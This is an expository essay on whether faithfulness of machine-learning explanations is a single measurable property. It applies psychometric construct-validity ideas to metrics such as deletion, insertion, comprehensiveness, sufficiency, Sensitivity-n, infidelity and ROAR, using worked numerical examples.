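# Is Explanation Faithfulness a Single Measurable Property?

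## Constructs, indicators and validity, applied to explanations

In research on explaining machine-learning models, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation of a model's output represents the way the model behaves or computes. Many models give no reasons for their outputs. A neural network may flag a scan or turn down a loan without showing what the decision was based on, so engineers use separate methods to produce explanations. One common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, an image region, an entry in a credit file) an importance score for one output. Another is a rationale, which selects a subset of features as important without scoring them. An explanation that misdescribes the model is no use to the people who depend on it, and may do harm. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček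 and Biega, 2026) describes some of these people: a clinician checking that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, a developer tracing an error to its cause, and an American lender legally required to state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

Researchers have devised many metrics for faithfulness. Most rely on masking, or replacing some features with a supposedly neutral value, such as zero, and recording how the output changes. The metrics often disagree, and it is an open question whether they measure one property, several properties, or mainly the effects of their own procedures.

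Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small case that shows what a disagreement looks like. A model takes four on-or-off features and gives a score of 20 when all four are on. Two attributions of that score rank the features differently and differ in their top two features. Sufficiency, a common metric, measures how far the score falls when all but the top two features are masked. A small fall is good because it suggests that those two features were enough. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the top two are masked. Here a large fall is good because it suggests that the model depended on them.

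| Attribution | Top two features | Score with only those kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with those masked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | second and third | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| C | third and fourth | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

Attribution S is more faithful than C on sufficiency but less faithful on comprehensiveness. A third attribution predicts exactly how much the score falls when any one feature is switched off. It gets a perfect result on a metric that compares predicted with observed changes, but ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

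Every number in the example is exact, so noise does not explain the reversal. The metrics are different functions, and computing them more carefully will not make them agree on these attributions. Shanklin and colleagues chose the model's scores to produce the reversal, so the example does not show how often it happens in real models. It also does not show that the metrics measure different properties, since two imperfect measures of a single property could also disagree on a pair of close cases.

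### Faithfulness and plausibility

Asking whether an explanation makes sense is the easiest way to judge it, but this measures its plausibility, or how convincing it looks to people, rather than its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models. Their example is a system with an added text generator that learns to explain decisions by imitating explanations people have written. Its output will read well but may have no connection with how the model reached its decision. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge reads a sensible account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

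Testing whether explanations improve people's work does not show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights describe nothing in the model. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not understand the model and so cannot tell whether the explanation is right.

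Jacovi and Goldberg want an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues want it to represent the model's behaviour for a particular input. These definitions differ slightly, since two models could behave alike but compute differently. Under either definition, nobody can see how faithful an explanation is and check a metric against it, except in special models whose workings researchers know in advance.

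### Constructs and their indicators

Psychologists faced this problem much earlier, with intelligence and anxiety. A construct is a property that people can't observe directly and instead infer from measurements. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. An indicator is an observable score used as evidence of the construct. Construct validity is the extent to which an indicator measures its construct, and it comes into question whenever testers have no outside criterion that they accept as fully adequate.

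For explanations, the construct is faithfulness and the indicators are scores on the various metrics. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) apply the terms this way in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, which covers explanations that identify high-level patterns inside a language model. They treat faithfulness and readability as two constructs that their measures may or may not capture.

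Psychologists correlate two tests across people, but evaluators of explanations have to choose what to correlate two metrics across. They could use individual attributions of single outputs, for example, or whole explanation methods averaged over a dataset. A correlation between metrics means little unless this choice is known, because two metrics could agree on which methods do best on average and still disagree about most individual attributions.

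Cronbach and Meehl used an invented case to show how validation works. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The high correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the low ones are evidence against ambition.

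*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets two separate requirements for validating a measure. Convergent validity requires evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity requires evidence that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. Testers tend to forget discriminant validity, and the paper cites a test of social intelligence that lacked it. The test's subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, generally lower than their correlations with subtests of mental alertness, so the data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate construct.

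A faithfulness metric should measure something other than plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to people. If a metric's scores correlate with people's plausibility ratings, the metric may be measuring plausibility. But some correlation is expected, because when a model reasons sensibly, a faithful explanation of it will also look sensible. The two properties diverge only in models that rely on something odd, such as a stray mark on a scan, because a faithful explanation of those models will look implausible.

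Campbell and Fiske also insisted that the agreeing measures be independent. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows reliability, which is how consistently a measure gives the same result on repetition, while agreement between very different methods shows validity. Reliability and validity are the two ends of a continuum. When an evaluator runs one masking metric twice with different random replacement values and gets matching scores, the match is evidence that the metric is reliable but almost no evidence that it measures faithfulness.

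Independence matters because every score depends on both the property and the procedure used to measure it. The variation that comes from the procedure is called method variance, and it can be large. Campbell and Fiske reprint figures from a 1937 study by Anderson, who measured drives in rats. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48, so the apparatus mattered more than the drive. The apparatus of a faithfulness metric includes the value that replaces a masked feature, the rule for choosing the top features, and the output that the evaluator records.

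### Four hypotheses about the metrics

We can use these ideas to state more precisely what might be happening when faithfulness metrics disagree. The metrics may all be indicators of one property. They may measure several related properties, such as whether the chosen features are enough for the output and whether the output depends on them. Their agreement may depend mainly on which procedures they share, as with Anderson's wheel. Or they may be mostly noise. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of correlations, once the evaluator has flipped the sign of metrics on which low scores are good, such as sufficiency.

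| Hypothesis | One metric, repeated | Same claim, different procedures | Different claims, same procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property | anything from modest to high | as high as reliability allows | as high as reliability allows |
| Several related properties | high | high | positive, clearly lower |
| Shared procedures | high | low | high |
| Mostly noise | low | low | low |

A "claim" in the table is what an evaluator takes the explanation to assert about the model. The patterns are idealised, and a real score can combine a weak signal of a common property, something specific to the claim, a large effect of the measurement procedure and some noise. It is therefore useful to estimate how much each contributes. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that the task is to state a test's degree of validity rather than pronounce it valid.

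Two explanations for why metrics cluster are the most easily confused: the metrics may measure several related properties, or they may share procedures. Suppose every metric in a study that tests whether the features are enough also blurs the masked part of an image, and every metric that tests for dependence paints it black. The metrics will form two clusters, and nobody can tell whether the claims being tested or the masking methods produced them. Separating the two explanations requires a design in which each claim is tested with each procedure. Campbell and Fiske proposed such a design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which is a table of all the correlations among several traits measured by several methods.

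A high correlation between two metrics can also mislead. An explanation that names more features will usually score better on sufficiency, because more of the input is kept, and on comprehensiveness, because more is removed, even if the extra features are badly chosen. So when explanations differ in length, the two metrics can correlate for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Conversely, Cronbach and Meehl note that two tests of the same construct will correlate weakly if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

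### Reliability and attenuation

Low correlations may also occur simply because the scores are imprecise. In classical test theory, a score consists of a true part and random error, and reliability is the variance of the true part divided by the variance of the whole score. Li and colleagues estimate reliability by computing a measure twice for each explanation and correlating the two sets of results. They give 0.9 as the usual minimum, and they dropped four candidate measures for low reliability, three of readability and one of faithfulness.

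Unreliability pulls down the correlation between two measures by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random error increases the standard deviations, but it doesn't change the covariance if the errors on the two measures are unrelated. The correlation therefore shrinks. This is called attenuation, and the correction for it goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's paper *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904).

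If two metrics measure exactly the same property, their true correlation is 1. But if their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. A researcher who found this might well report that the metrics must capture partly different aspects of faithfulness, when in fact both measure the same one with a lot of random error. A low correlation alone therefore does not prove that two metrics measure different constructs.

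The formula can also be used to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. An observed correlation of 0.30 between those two metrics implies a true correlation of about 0.55, which is substantial but far from identity. If the metrics had reliabilities of 0.95, the same 0.30 would imply a true correlation of about 0.32, and the metrics would be measuring rather different things. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports the 0.30 without the reliabilities. Spearman (1910) thought a correlation generally had little scientific value if it depended on how efficiently the things had been measured.

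Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists several limits of the correction, taken from an article by Muchinsky: it does not improve the measures, it does not replace precise measurement, and corrected correlations are unsuitable for statistical hypothesis tests. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is often false for faithfulness metrics. Two metrics that score the same randomly masked inputs will share any chance errors that come from those inputs. Campbell and Fiske describe this effect for ratings, where errors correlate within one method and raise the correlations, but are independent across methods and lower them. So unreliability can itself produce a pattern that looks like an effect of shared procedures.

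A metric's reliability also depends on what is repeated. A metric that masks with a fixed value is deterministic, so running it twice on the same attribution gives the same score, and its reliability in that sense is perfect. But if an evaluator measures how faithful an explanation *method* is by averaging the metric over a hundred inputs, a different hundred might give a different ranking of methods. Li and colleagues treat consistency across subsets of the data as a separate kind of reliability. Correcting a correlation between rankings of methods requires this reliability across subsets, not the reliability across repeated runs.

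### Reflective and formative measurement

The reasoning about convergence assumes that measurement is reflective, meaning that the construct causes the scores, so the scores should correlate. For example, a fever raises the reading of every thermometer used on the patient, and if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong.

In formative measurement, the scores jointly define the construct. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which is made up of income, education and occupation. These components may correlate but need not, so a doctorate paired with a small salary is no evidence that either was misrecorded. Cronbach and Meehl came close to the distinction, without naming it, when they wrote that correlations among a test's items support its validity only if the theory of the trait calls for them.

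The choice changes how to interpret the two attributions in the opening example. If faithfulness is a single property that causes both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, then either S or C is more faithful, and one of the two metrics has ranked them wrongly. If instead an explanation is faithful to the extent that its features are enough for the output *and* the output depends on them, neither metric is wrong. S is better by one point on sufficiency and C is better by four on comprehensiveness, so the overall ranking depends on how the two are weighted. C wins with equal weights, and S wins only if sufficiency counts for more than four times as much as comprehensiveness. Whoever chooses the weights has to justify them, and correlations can't provide that justification.

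Dropping one metric out of ten loses some precision under a reflective reading, but it changes what "faithful" means under a formative one. Reliability still matters for a formative composite, because a noisy component makes the total noisy, but low correlation between the components is not a defect.

Correlations cannot establish which reading is right, because low correlations are consistent with both a formative composite and several properties that should not be combined into one score. The choice requires an argument about what an explanation claims. Shanklin and colleagues therefore reserve the convergence test for metrics that are alternative ways of measuring an agreed quantity. In published evaluations, researchers tend to make this choice without stating it. They treat faithfulness as formative when they average sufficiency and comprehensiveness into one score on the grounds that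 each covers something the other misses, and as reflective when they discard a metric because it fails to correlate with the others.

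## What the main faithfulness metrics compute

Faithfulness metrics differ in which altered copies of an input they run through the model and in how they use the resulting scores. To compare them, let x be the input and s(x) the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. For a set of features S, x∖S is the input with the features in S masked, and x[S] is the input with only those features left. An attribution φ gives feature j the importance φⱼ, and Tₖ is the set of the k features with the highest importance. R is a rationale.

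The arithmetic below uses one small constructed model, which stands for no real system. It has four on-or-off features and this score:

s = 0.6 × OR(a, b) + 0.4 × AND(c, d)

The score includes 0.6 if at least one of a and b is on, and another 0.4 if both c and d are on. All four features are on, so the score is 1.0. Masking a feature switches it off.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, an evaluator masks the features one after another, most important first, and records the score at each step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this procedure to compare heatmaps, which are attributions displayed as images. They summarised the curve by the area over it:

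AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x∖Tₖ)]

L is the number of masking steps, and the result is averaged over many images. A larger area is better. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) report the area under the curve instead, so a smaller area is better. For a single image, the two measures are nearly interchangeable because s(x) does not depend on the explanation.

Deletion tests whether removing the highest-ranked features lowers the model's score fastest. It uses only the order of the features, so two attributions with the same order get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the importance to a single feature and the other spreads it almost evenly.

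Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, runs the other way. The evaluator starts from an image with everything masked, restores the most important features first, and averages the score over the steps:

insertion = the average of s(x[Tₖ]) over the steps

A high insertion score is good and is taken to mean that the top features restore the model's score quickly. An evaluator can also run insertion or deletion with the least important features first, which reverses the preferred direction. In deletion, a good attribution then keeps the model's score high for as long as possible. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, count the two orders as separate metrics because they test opposite ends of the ranking.

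This appears to give four metrics, but if the evaluator carries on until every feature is masked, there are only two. Restoring the k most important of d features produces exactly the same input as masking the d − k least important ones. Suppose an attribution ranks the features of the constructed model a, b, c, d:

| Features present | none | a | a, b | a, b, c | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

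Read from left to right, this is insertion with the most important features first, and read from right to left, it is deletion with the least important first. Gevaert and colleagues state that the two are equal at full length, as are the other pair of opposite orders. Their formulas actually give slightly different averages, because both run from the first step to the last. Insertion therefore includes the intact input but not the empty one, while deletion includes the empty input but not the intact one. In the example, insertion comes to 0.70 and deletion to 0.45. The gap, [s(x) − s(everything masked)]/d, is the same for every explanation, so the two metrics always rank explanations identically, and a perfect correlation between them would not be evidence about faithfulness.

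The identity fails if the two procedures mask differently, as they do in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings, so blurring barely changes the score. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because the classifier may classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. They also note that the blurred start gives every method a higher score. Both choices are sensible, but as a result, a difference between the two published scores reflects a change in masking value as well as direction.

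The identity also fails if the evaluator stops early, which is common. Samek and colleagues masked 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, and Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15%. Other studies have used 3.6%, 30% or 50%, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). With an early stop, the evaluator tests deletion only on nearly intact images and insertion only on nearly empty ones. Even in a full run, the first steps strongly influence both scores, as *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out.

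*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better metric because it tests the model close to the real input, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The paper also finds that insertion rewards spread-out heatmaps and deletion rewards sharp ones. It uses this to explain why its own method does best on deletion while RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation method, does best on insertion. The argument is a good reason to be wary of scores on nearly blank images. But deleting the most important features first doesn't test whether those features are enough by themselves, so deletion can't replace insertion for that purpose.

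### Masking values, units and output scores

Every metric that masks features needs a replacement value, and none is neutral in all cases. Gevaert and colleagues consider three for images. Replacing a pixel with the average value removes little information if the pixel was already close to average. Random noise removes more, but both noise and constant values introduce sharp edges and specks unlike anything in the training data. The model may respond arbitrarily to them. Blurring avoids most of these artifacts but may leave the information in place.

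Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise because they wanted a region to count as highly relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. This choice affected their results. On one of their three image collections, heatmaps built from the model's derivatives did worse than a random ordering. Samek and colleagues do not conclude that the derivatives were wrong. A derivative describes how the score responds to a tiny change in a particular direction, and a heatmap can show this accurately but still poorly predict what happens when noise replaces whole regions.

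The evaluator also chooses the unit to remove. An attribution that highlights the few most damaging pixels may score well when they mask individual pixels but badly when they mask whole segments of the image. Gevaert and colleagues also test segment masking.

The choice of output score is easier to overlook, but it can change which attribution ranks higher. Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability of the predicted class, while Gevaert and colleagues record the logit, which is the raw score before the model converts its outputs to probabilities. In a model with two classes, suppose that two deletion steps leave logits of 4 and 4 under one attribution, and 9 and 0 under another. The average logits are 4 and 4.5, so the first attribution ranks higher, since lower scores are better under deletion. The probabilities average about 0.98 and 0.75, which puts the second attribution ahead. With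 more than two classes, the score for the original class may hardly change while another class overtakes it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore add a metric that counts how many pixels the evaluator must remove before the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion and insertion come from work on images. The corresponding metrics for text are in DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Both metrics score a rationale:

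comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x[R])

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the rationale, and sufficiency tests whether the rationale is enough to produce it. When the rationale R is the top k features of an attribution, comprehensiveness is how far the deletion curve has fallen from the original prediction score after k features are removed, and sufficiency is how far the insertion curve is still below that score after k features are added.

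In the constructed model, the two metrics rank the one-feature rationales {a} and {c} in opposite orders:

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only it | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {c} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| {a, b} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {c, d} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Masking a does not change the score, because b still satisfies the OR, so {a} has a comprehensiveness of 0. Keeping only a leaves a score of 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.4. Masking c makes the AND false and lowers the score by 0.4, so {c} has a comprehensiveness of 0.4. Keeping only c leaves a score of 0, so its sufficiency is 1.0, the worst possible here. {c} therefore scores better than {a} on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

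It is true both that the prediction does not depend on a and that a supports most of it. Redundant features such as a and b tend to score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, while features that work only in combination tend to show the opposite pattern. Both kinds are common in language. A film review may call the film "superb" and later "wonderful", either of which is enough to show that the review is positive, while "not" and "bad" have to be read together.

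Whether the two metrics conflict also depends on the size of the rationale. Among pairs of features, {a, b} has the highest comprehensiveness, and no pair has better sufficiency. An evaluator who tested only pairs would report that the metrics agree on the best rationale for this model.

Rationale size is hard to choose because texts vary so much in length. Shanklin and colleagues note that, for attributions, the benchmark averages each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One percent is about 48 tokens in the dataset with the longest documents, which average 4,761 tokens, but less than one token in the dataset with the shortest, which average 16. To remove tokens, DeYoung and colleagues delete them instead of replacing them, so the model's input is shorter and often ungrammatical. They present the metrics as a starting point and say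 that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation

The metrics described so far use importance scores only to rank features. Other metrics treat the scores as predictions of how much the output will change. Ancona and colleagues proposed a strict version, Sensitivity-n, in 2018. According to Gevaert and colleagues, an attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for *every* set of n features, the importance scores add up to exactly the fall in the model's output when those features are removed.

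No attribution method achieves this for every n, so evaluators compute a correlation instead:

Sensitivity-n = the correlation, over sets S of n features, between (the sum of φⱼ for j in S) and (s(x) − s(x∖S))

Bhatt, Weller and Moura later defined faithfulness correlation. As Shanklin and colleagues write it, this metric has the same formula, with replacement values taken from a fixed baseline. Two studies may therefore use different names for the same calculation. Their calculations may also differ under a shared name if they choose different values of n or different baselines.

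The Shapley attribution of the constructed model illustrates how much n matters. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a model, the method switches the features on one at a time, measures how much each raises the score, and averages over all possible orders. Feature a adds 0.6 if it comes before b and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so a gets 0.3, and so does b. Feature c adds 0.4 only if d is already on, which also happens in half of the orders, so c and d get 0.2 each. The attribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), which adds up to the full score of 1.0.

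The model is small enough to test every set of features:

| Features masked | Number of such sets | Sum of attributions | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| c or d | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| one of a, b and one of c, d | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c and d | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| all except a, or all except b | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| all except c, or all except d | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

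The correlation is −1 when n = 1, because the features with the higher attribution produce the smaller fall, and +1 when n = 3, because the sets with the higher total attribution produce the larger fall.

The case of n = 2 takes more work. The six sums average 0.5, and the six falls average 2.6/6, or about 0.433. The set {a, b} is 0.1 above the average sum and 0.167 above the average fall, which contributes 0.0167 to the sum of products. The set {c, d} is 0.1 below the average sum and 0.033 below the average fall, which contributes 0.0033. The four mixed sets have exactly the average sum and contribute nothing. The total is 0.02. The squared deviations add up to 0.02 for the sums and 0.0333 for the falls, so:

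correlation = 0.02 / √(0.02 × 0.0333) ≈ 0.77

The same attribution of the same output thus scores −1, 0.77 or +1, depending on how many features the evaluator removes at a time. The extreme values arise partly because the example is small. With n = 1 or n = 3 the data contain only two distinct points, and a correlation between two points that differ on both measures must be −1 or +1. The important result is the change of sign. Because the calculation uses every possible set, the disagreement comes from what each version measures, not from sampling noise.

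With n = 1, the evaluator removes one feature and keeps the rest. Removing only a or only b makes no difference, because either can substitute for the other. Shapley values average over cases in which much of the input is missing, and a and b do matter in those cases.

An attribution that records the fall from removing each feature alone would be (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4). It scores +1 when n = 1, −0.77 when n = 2 and −1 when n = 3. The Shapley attribution gets the same scores with opposite signs, so the choice of n determines which attribution scores higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove a related result for lists of a fixed number of reasons. If the evaluator mixes set sizes using a particular weighting, and correlates the fall in the model's score with the share of the listed reasons removed, the list with the largest Shapley values always gets the best faithfulness score. Such an evaluation would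 therefore favour Shapley explanations by construction.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted amounts are right. When n = 3, the Shapley sums of 0.7 and 0.8 predict almost equal falls, but the real falls are 0.4 and 1.0. The attribution still gets a perfect +1, although it is far from satisfying the strict definition.

Real images also introduce sampling noise. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but Gevaert and colleagues use 100 random sets, as Ancona and colleagues did. To reduce the problem, Gevaert and colleagues also propose a version that removes random segments, because an image has far fewer segments than pixels.

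### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also treats the attribution as a prediction but penalises errors in the amount. The evaluator subtracts a random perturbation I from the input, compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs, and averages the squared difference:

infidelity = the average, over perturbations I, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

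Here φ·I is the sum of each importance score times the change in its feature. Low infidelity is good. An online catalogue of metrics hosted by DFKI, a German AI research centre, groups infidelity with Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation because all three compare an explanation with the model's observed response to perturbations. But squared error and correlation can give very different results. If the perturbation switches off every possible set of n features in turn, the Shapley attribution above has an infidelity of 0.065 for both n = 1 and n = 3, where its correlations were −1 and +1 respectively, and about 0.007 for n = 2.

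The multiplication by I also changes what an importance score means. Suppose a model's score is twice the value of a single input, which is currently 3. Resetting the input to 0 lowers the score by 6. The correct attribution under Sensitivity-n's strict definition is 6, the whole effect of removing the feature. Under infidelity it is 2, the effect per unit of change, because the formula multiplies the attribution by 3. The two values are the same when every feature is 0 or 1 and the baseline is zero, but not on ordinary images. An attribution method designed to report whole effects may therefore do badly on infidelity just because the metric treats its attributions as effects per unit of change.

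Gevaert and colleagues use a version that first multiplies the predictions by the constant that makes them fit best, so that methods with different scales can be compared. This removes the penalty for an attribution that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but it does not fix the confusion between effects and rates, because there the factor varies from feature to feature.

The main choice left open is the distribution of perturbations. Gevaert and colleagues try two from the original paper: replacing the entire image with noise around a zero baseline, and removing square patches at random. These can favour different explanations. In the constructed model, the attribution (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) has an infidelity of zero when the perturbations remove one feature at a time, against 0.065 for the Shapley attribution. If the only perturbation removes all four features, the Shapley attribution correctly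 predicts a fall of 1.0 and has an infidelity of zero, while its rival predicts 0.8 and scores 0.04. (These figures use the formula without the rescaling.)

### Remove and retrain

All these metrics share a weakness, which is that a masked input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. When the score falls, the model may have lost something it relied on, or it may just be reacting to a strange picture. Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain procedure, ROAR, was an attempt to separate the two. The evaluator masks the top-ranked features in every image of the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy has been lost:

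ROAR loss at t% = accuracy(f, original test images) − accuracy(fₜ, test images with their top t% of features masked)

The original model is f, and fₜ is a model of the same design trained on images masked in the same way. A large loss counts as evidence of faithfulness. The idea is that fₜ learns during training that the masking value carries no information, so any remaining loss must come from the removed features.

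Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures something else. The retrained model can learn to use parts of the image that the original ignored. Suppose two features are always identical in the training data, and f relies heavily on one of them, slightly on some third feature, and not at all on the duplicate. A faithful attribution of f ranks the heavily used feature first. When ROAR masks that feature, the new model learns to use the duplicate, and accuracy doesn't change. An attribution that wrongly ranked the third feature first could cause a larger drop in accuracy and so score better. ROAR therefore tests whether the top-ranked features hold information that the rest of the data cannot replace, which is useful information about the dataset but not about how f reached its decision. Shanklin and colleagues fit the other metrics into a common formula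 but also exclude ROAR, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Gevaert and colleagues also doubt that retraining fully solves the original problem. The masked region has a shape and a position, and the retrained model can learn from both. If a heatmap highlights a bird's outline and the evaluator fills it with grey, the grey shape still looks like a bird.

ROAR also requires an attribution for every training image and a new model for every masking level, so it evaluates explanation methods over a whole dataset. A lender could not use it to check whether the reasons given to one applicant were faithful.

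## Conceptual analysis: one incomplete requirement or several properties

In the last section, sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave opposite rankings on a four-feature model with no noise, so imprecision can't be the only reason that metrics disagree. Shanklin and colleagues offer another reason. They argue that faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model, but an incomplete one because it leaves open what the explanation claims. Each metric is based on a different claim. Evaluators should therefore ask which claim suits how the explanation will be used, instead of looking for the one correct metric.

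### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues first rewrite the metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts:

- a comparison distribution ν, which fixes the altered inputs x′ that the evaluator runs through the model and how much weight each gets
- an assessment rule ℓ, which turns the model's scores for x and x′ into a result for that comparison
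- an aggregation 𝒜, which combines the results into one number

faithfulness of explanation e = 𝒜 [ℓ(x, x′)], over altered inputs x′ drawn from ν

A specification is a choice of all three parts. Comprehensiveness uses a single altered input, with the rationale removed, and assesses it by the fall in the model's score. Samek and colleagues' area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) applies the same assessment rule to a series of altered inputs and averages the falls.

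Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics this way. The last section did not cover two of them, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). For both, the evaluator adds random noise to some features and records the absolute change in the model's output.

| Group | Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
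|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | random perturbations | predicted changes close to observed ones | mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | random sets of n features masked | predicted changes that track observed ones | correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | a large fall in the score | single result |
| Dependence | AOPC | top features masked, in growing sets | large falls | mean |
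| Dependence | PGI | noise added to the top features | large changes in either direction | mean |
| Retained support or invariance | Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | a small fall | single result |
| Retained support or invariance | Insertion | top features restored, in growing sets | high scores | mean |
| Retained support or invariance | PGU | noise added to all but the top features | small changes in either direction | mean |

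Each group tests a different kind of claim. Correspondence metrics test whether the importance scores predict or track changes in the output. Dependence metrics test whether disturbing the named features changes the output. The last group tests whether the named features alone keep the score high, or whether disturbing the other features leaves the score unchanged.

Metrics in the same group can still conflict. Suppose that disturbing the top features raises the score for the predicted class from 0.6 to 0.9. PGI counts this change of 0.3 in the explanation's favour, but comprehensiveness would record it as −0.3 because it rewards only falls in the score.

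A rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. Shanklin and colleagues add four conditions to keep the three parts separate. The evaluator must choose the altered inputs without consulting the model's scores for them. The assessment may use the model only through its scores for the original and altered inputs. The aggregation must depend only on the assessments, and if these are single numbers, raising one must never lower the result. Finally, the choice of inputs or the assessment must use the explanation.

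These conditions are loose enough that many metrics will satisfy them, so finding eight that do is weak evidence that the eight measure one thing. Average rainfall and average exam marks can also be written in a common form, though they measure different things. The functional is more useful for showing exactly where two metrics differ.

### Three sources of disagreement

Following earlier work on measurement in the social sciences, Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement between metrics:

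- **Rival concepts.** People may disagree about what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. Some might call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, and others if removing what it names lowers the model's score.
- **Different specifications.** People may agree that an explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour but spell out different claims.
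- **Different indicators.** People may agree on the exact quantity and estimate it by different procedures, each with its own errors. They might, for example, approximate an agreed distribution of altered inputs in two ways.

How to resolve disagreement among faithfulness metrics depends on its source. If the metrics rely on rival concepts, researchers need to argue about what faithfulness means. If they use different specifications, researchers need to decide which claim matters in a given setting. Researchers need to test for convergence only if the metrics use different indicators. Shanklin and colleagues think that different specifications best explain the disagreement among their eight metrics, though they allow that it may have more than one source.

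Against rival concepts, they point out that all eight metrics judge an explanation's accuracy by the same standard, the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. But their conditions admit only metrics that work this way. A metric that inspected the model's internal computation, as in their own example of a rival concept, would have been excluded from the table. The uniformity is therefore partly a result of their conditions and does not show that researchers in general share one concept. They do limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and exclude metrics that retrain the model.

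### Exact reconstruction and imperfect instruments

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics must define different quantities, rather than serve as different indicators of one property. Their reason is that each reconstruction reproduces its metric exactly, so no metric is a rough computation of another.

This argument proves too much, because if exact reconstruction settled what an instrument measures, any two imperfect instruments with different formulas would measure different quantities. A mercury thermometer registers the volume of a liquid, and an electronic one registers the resistance of a wire. An engineer could write an exact formula for each reading, and the formulas would differ, but both instruments still indicate temperature. An exact formula specifies what an instrument computes but leaves open what its reading is evidence of.

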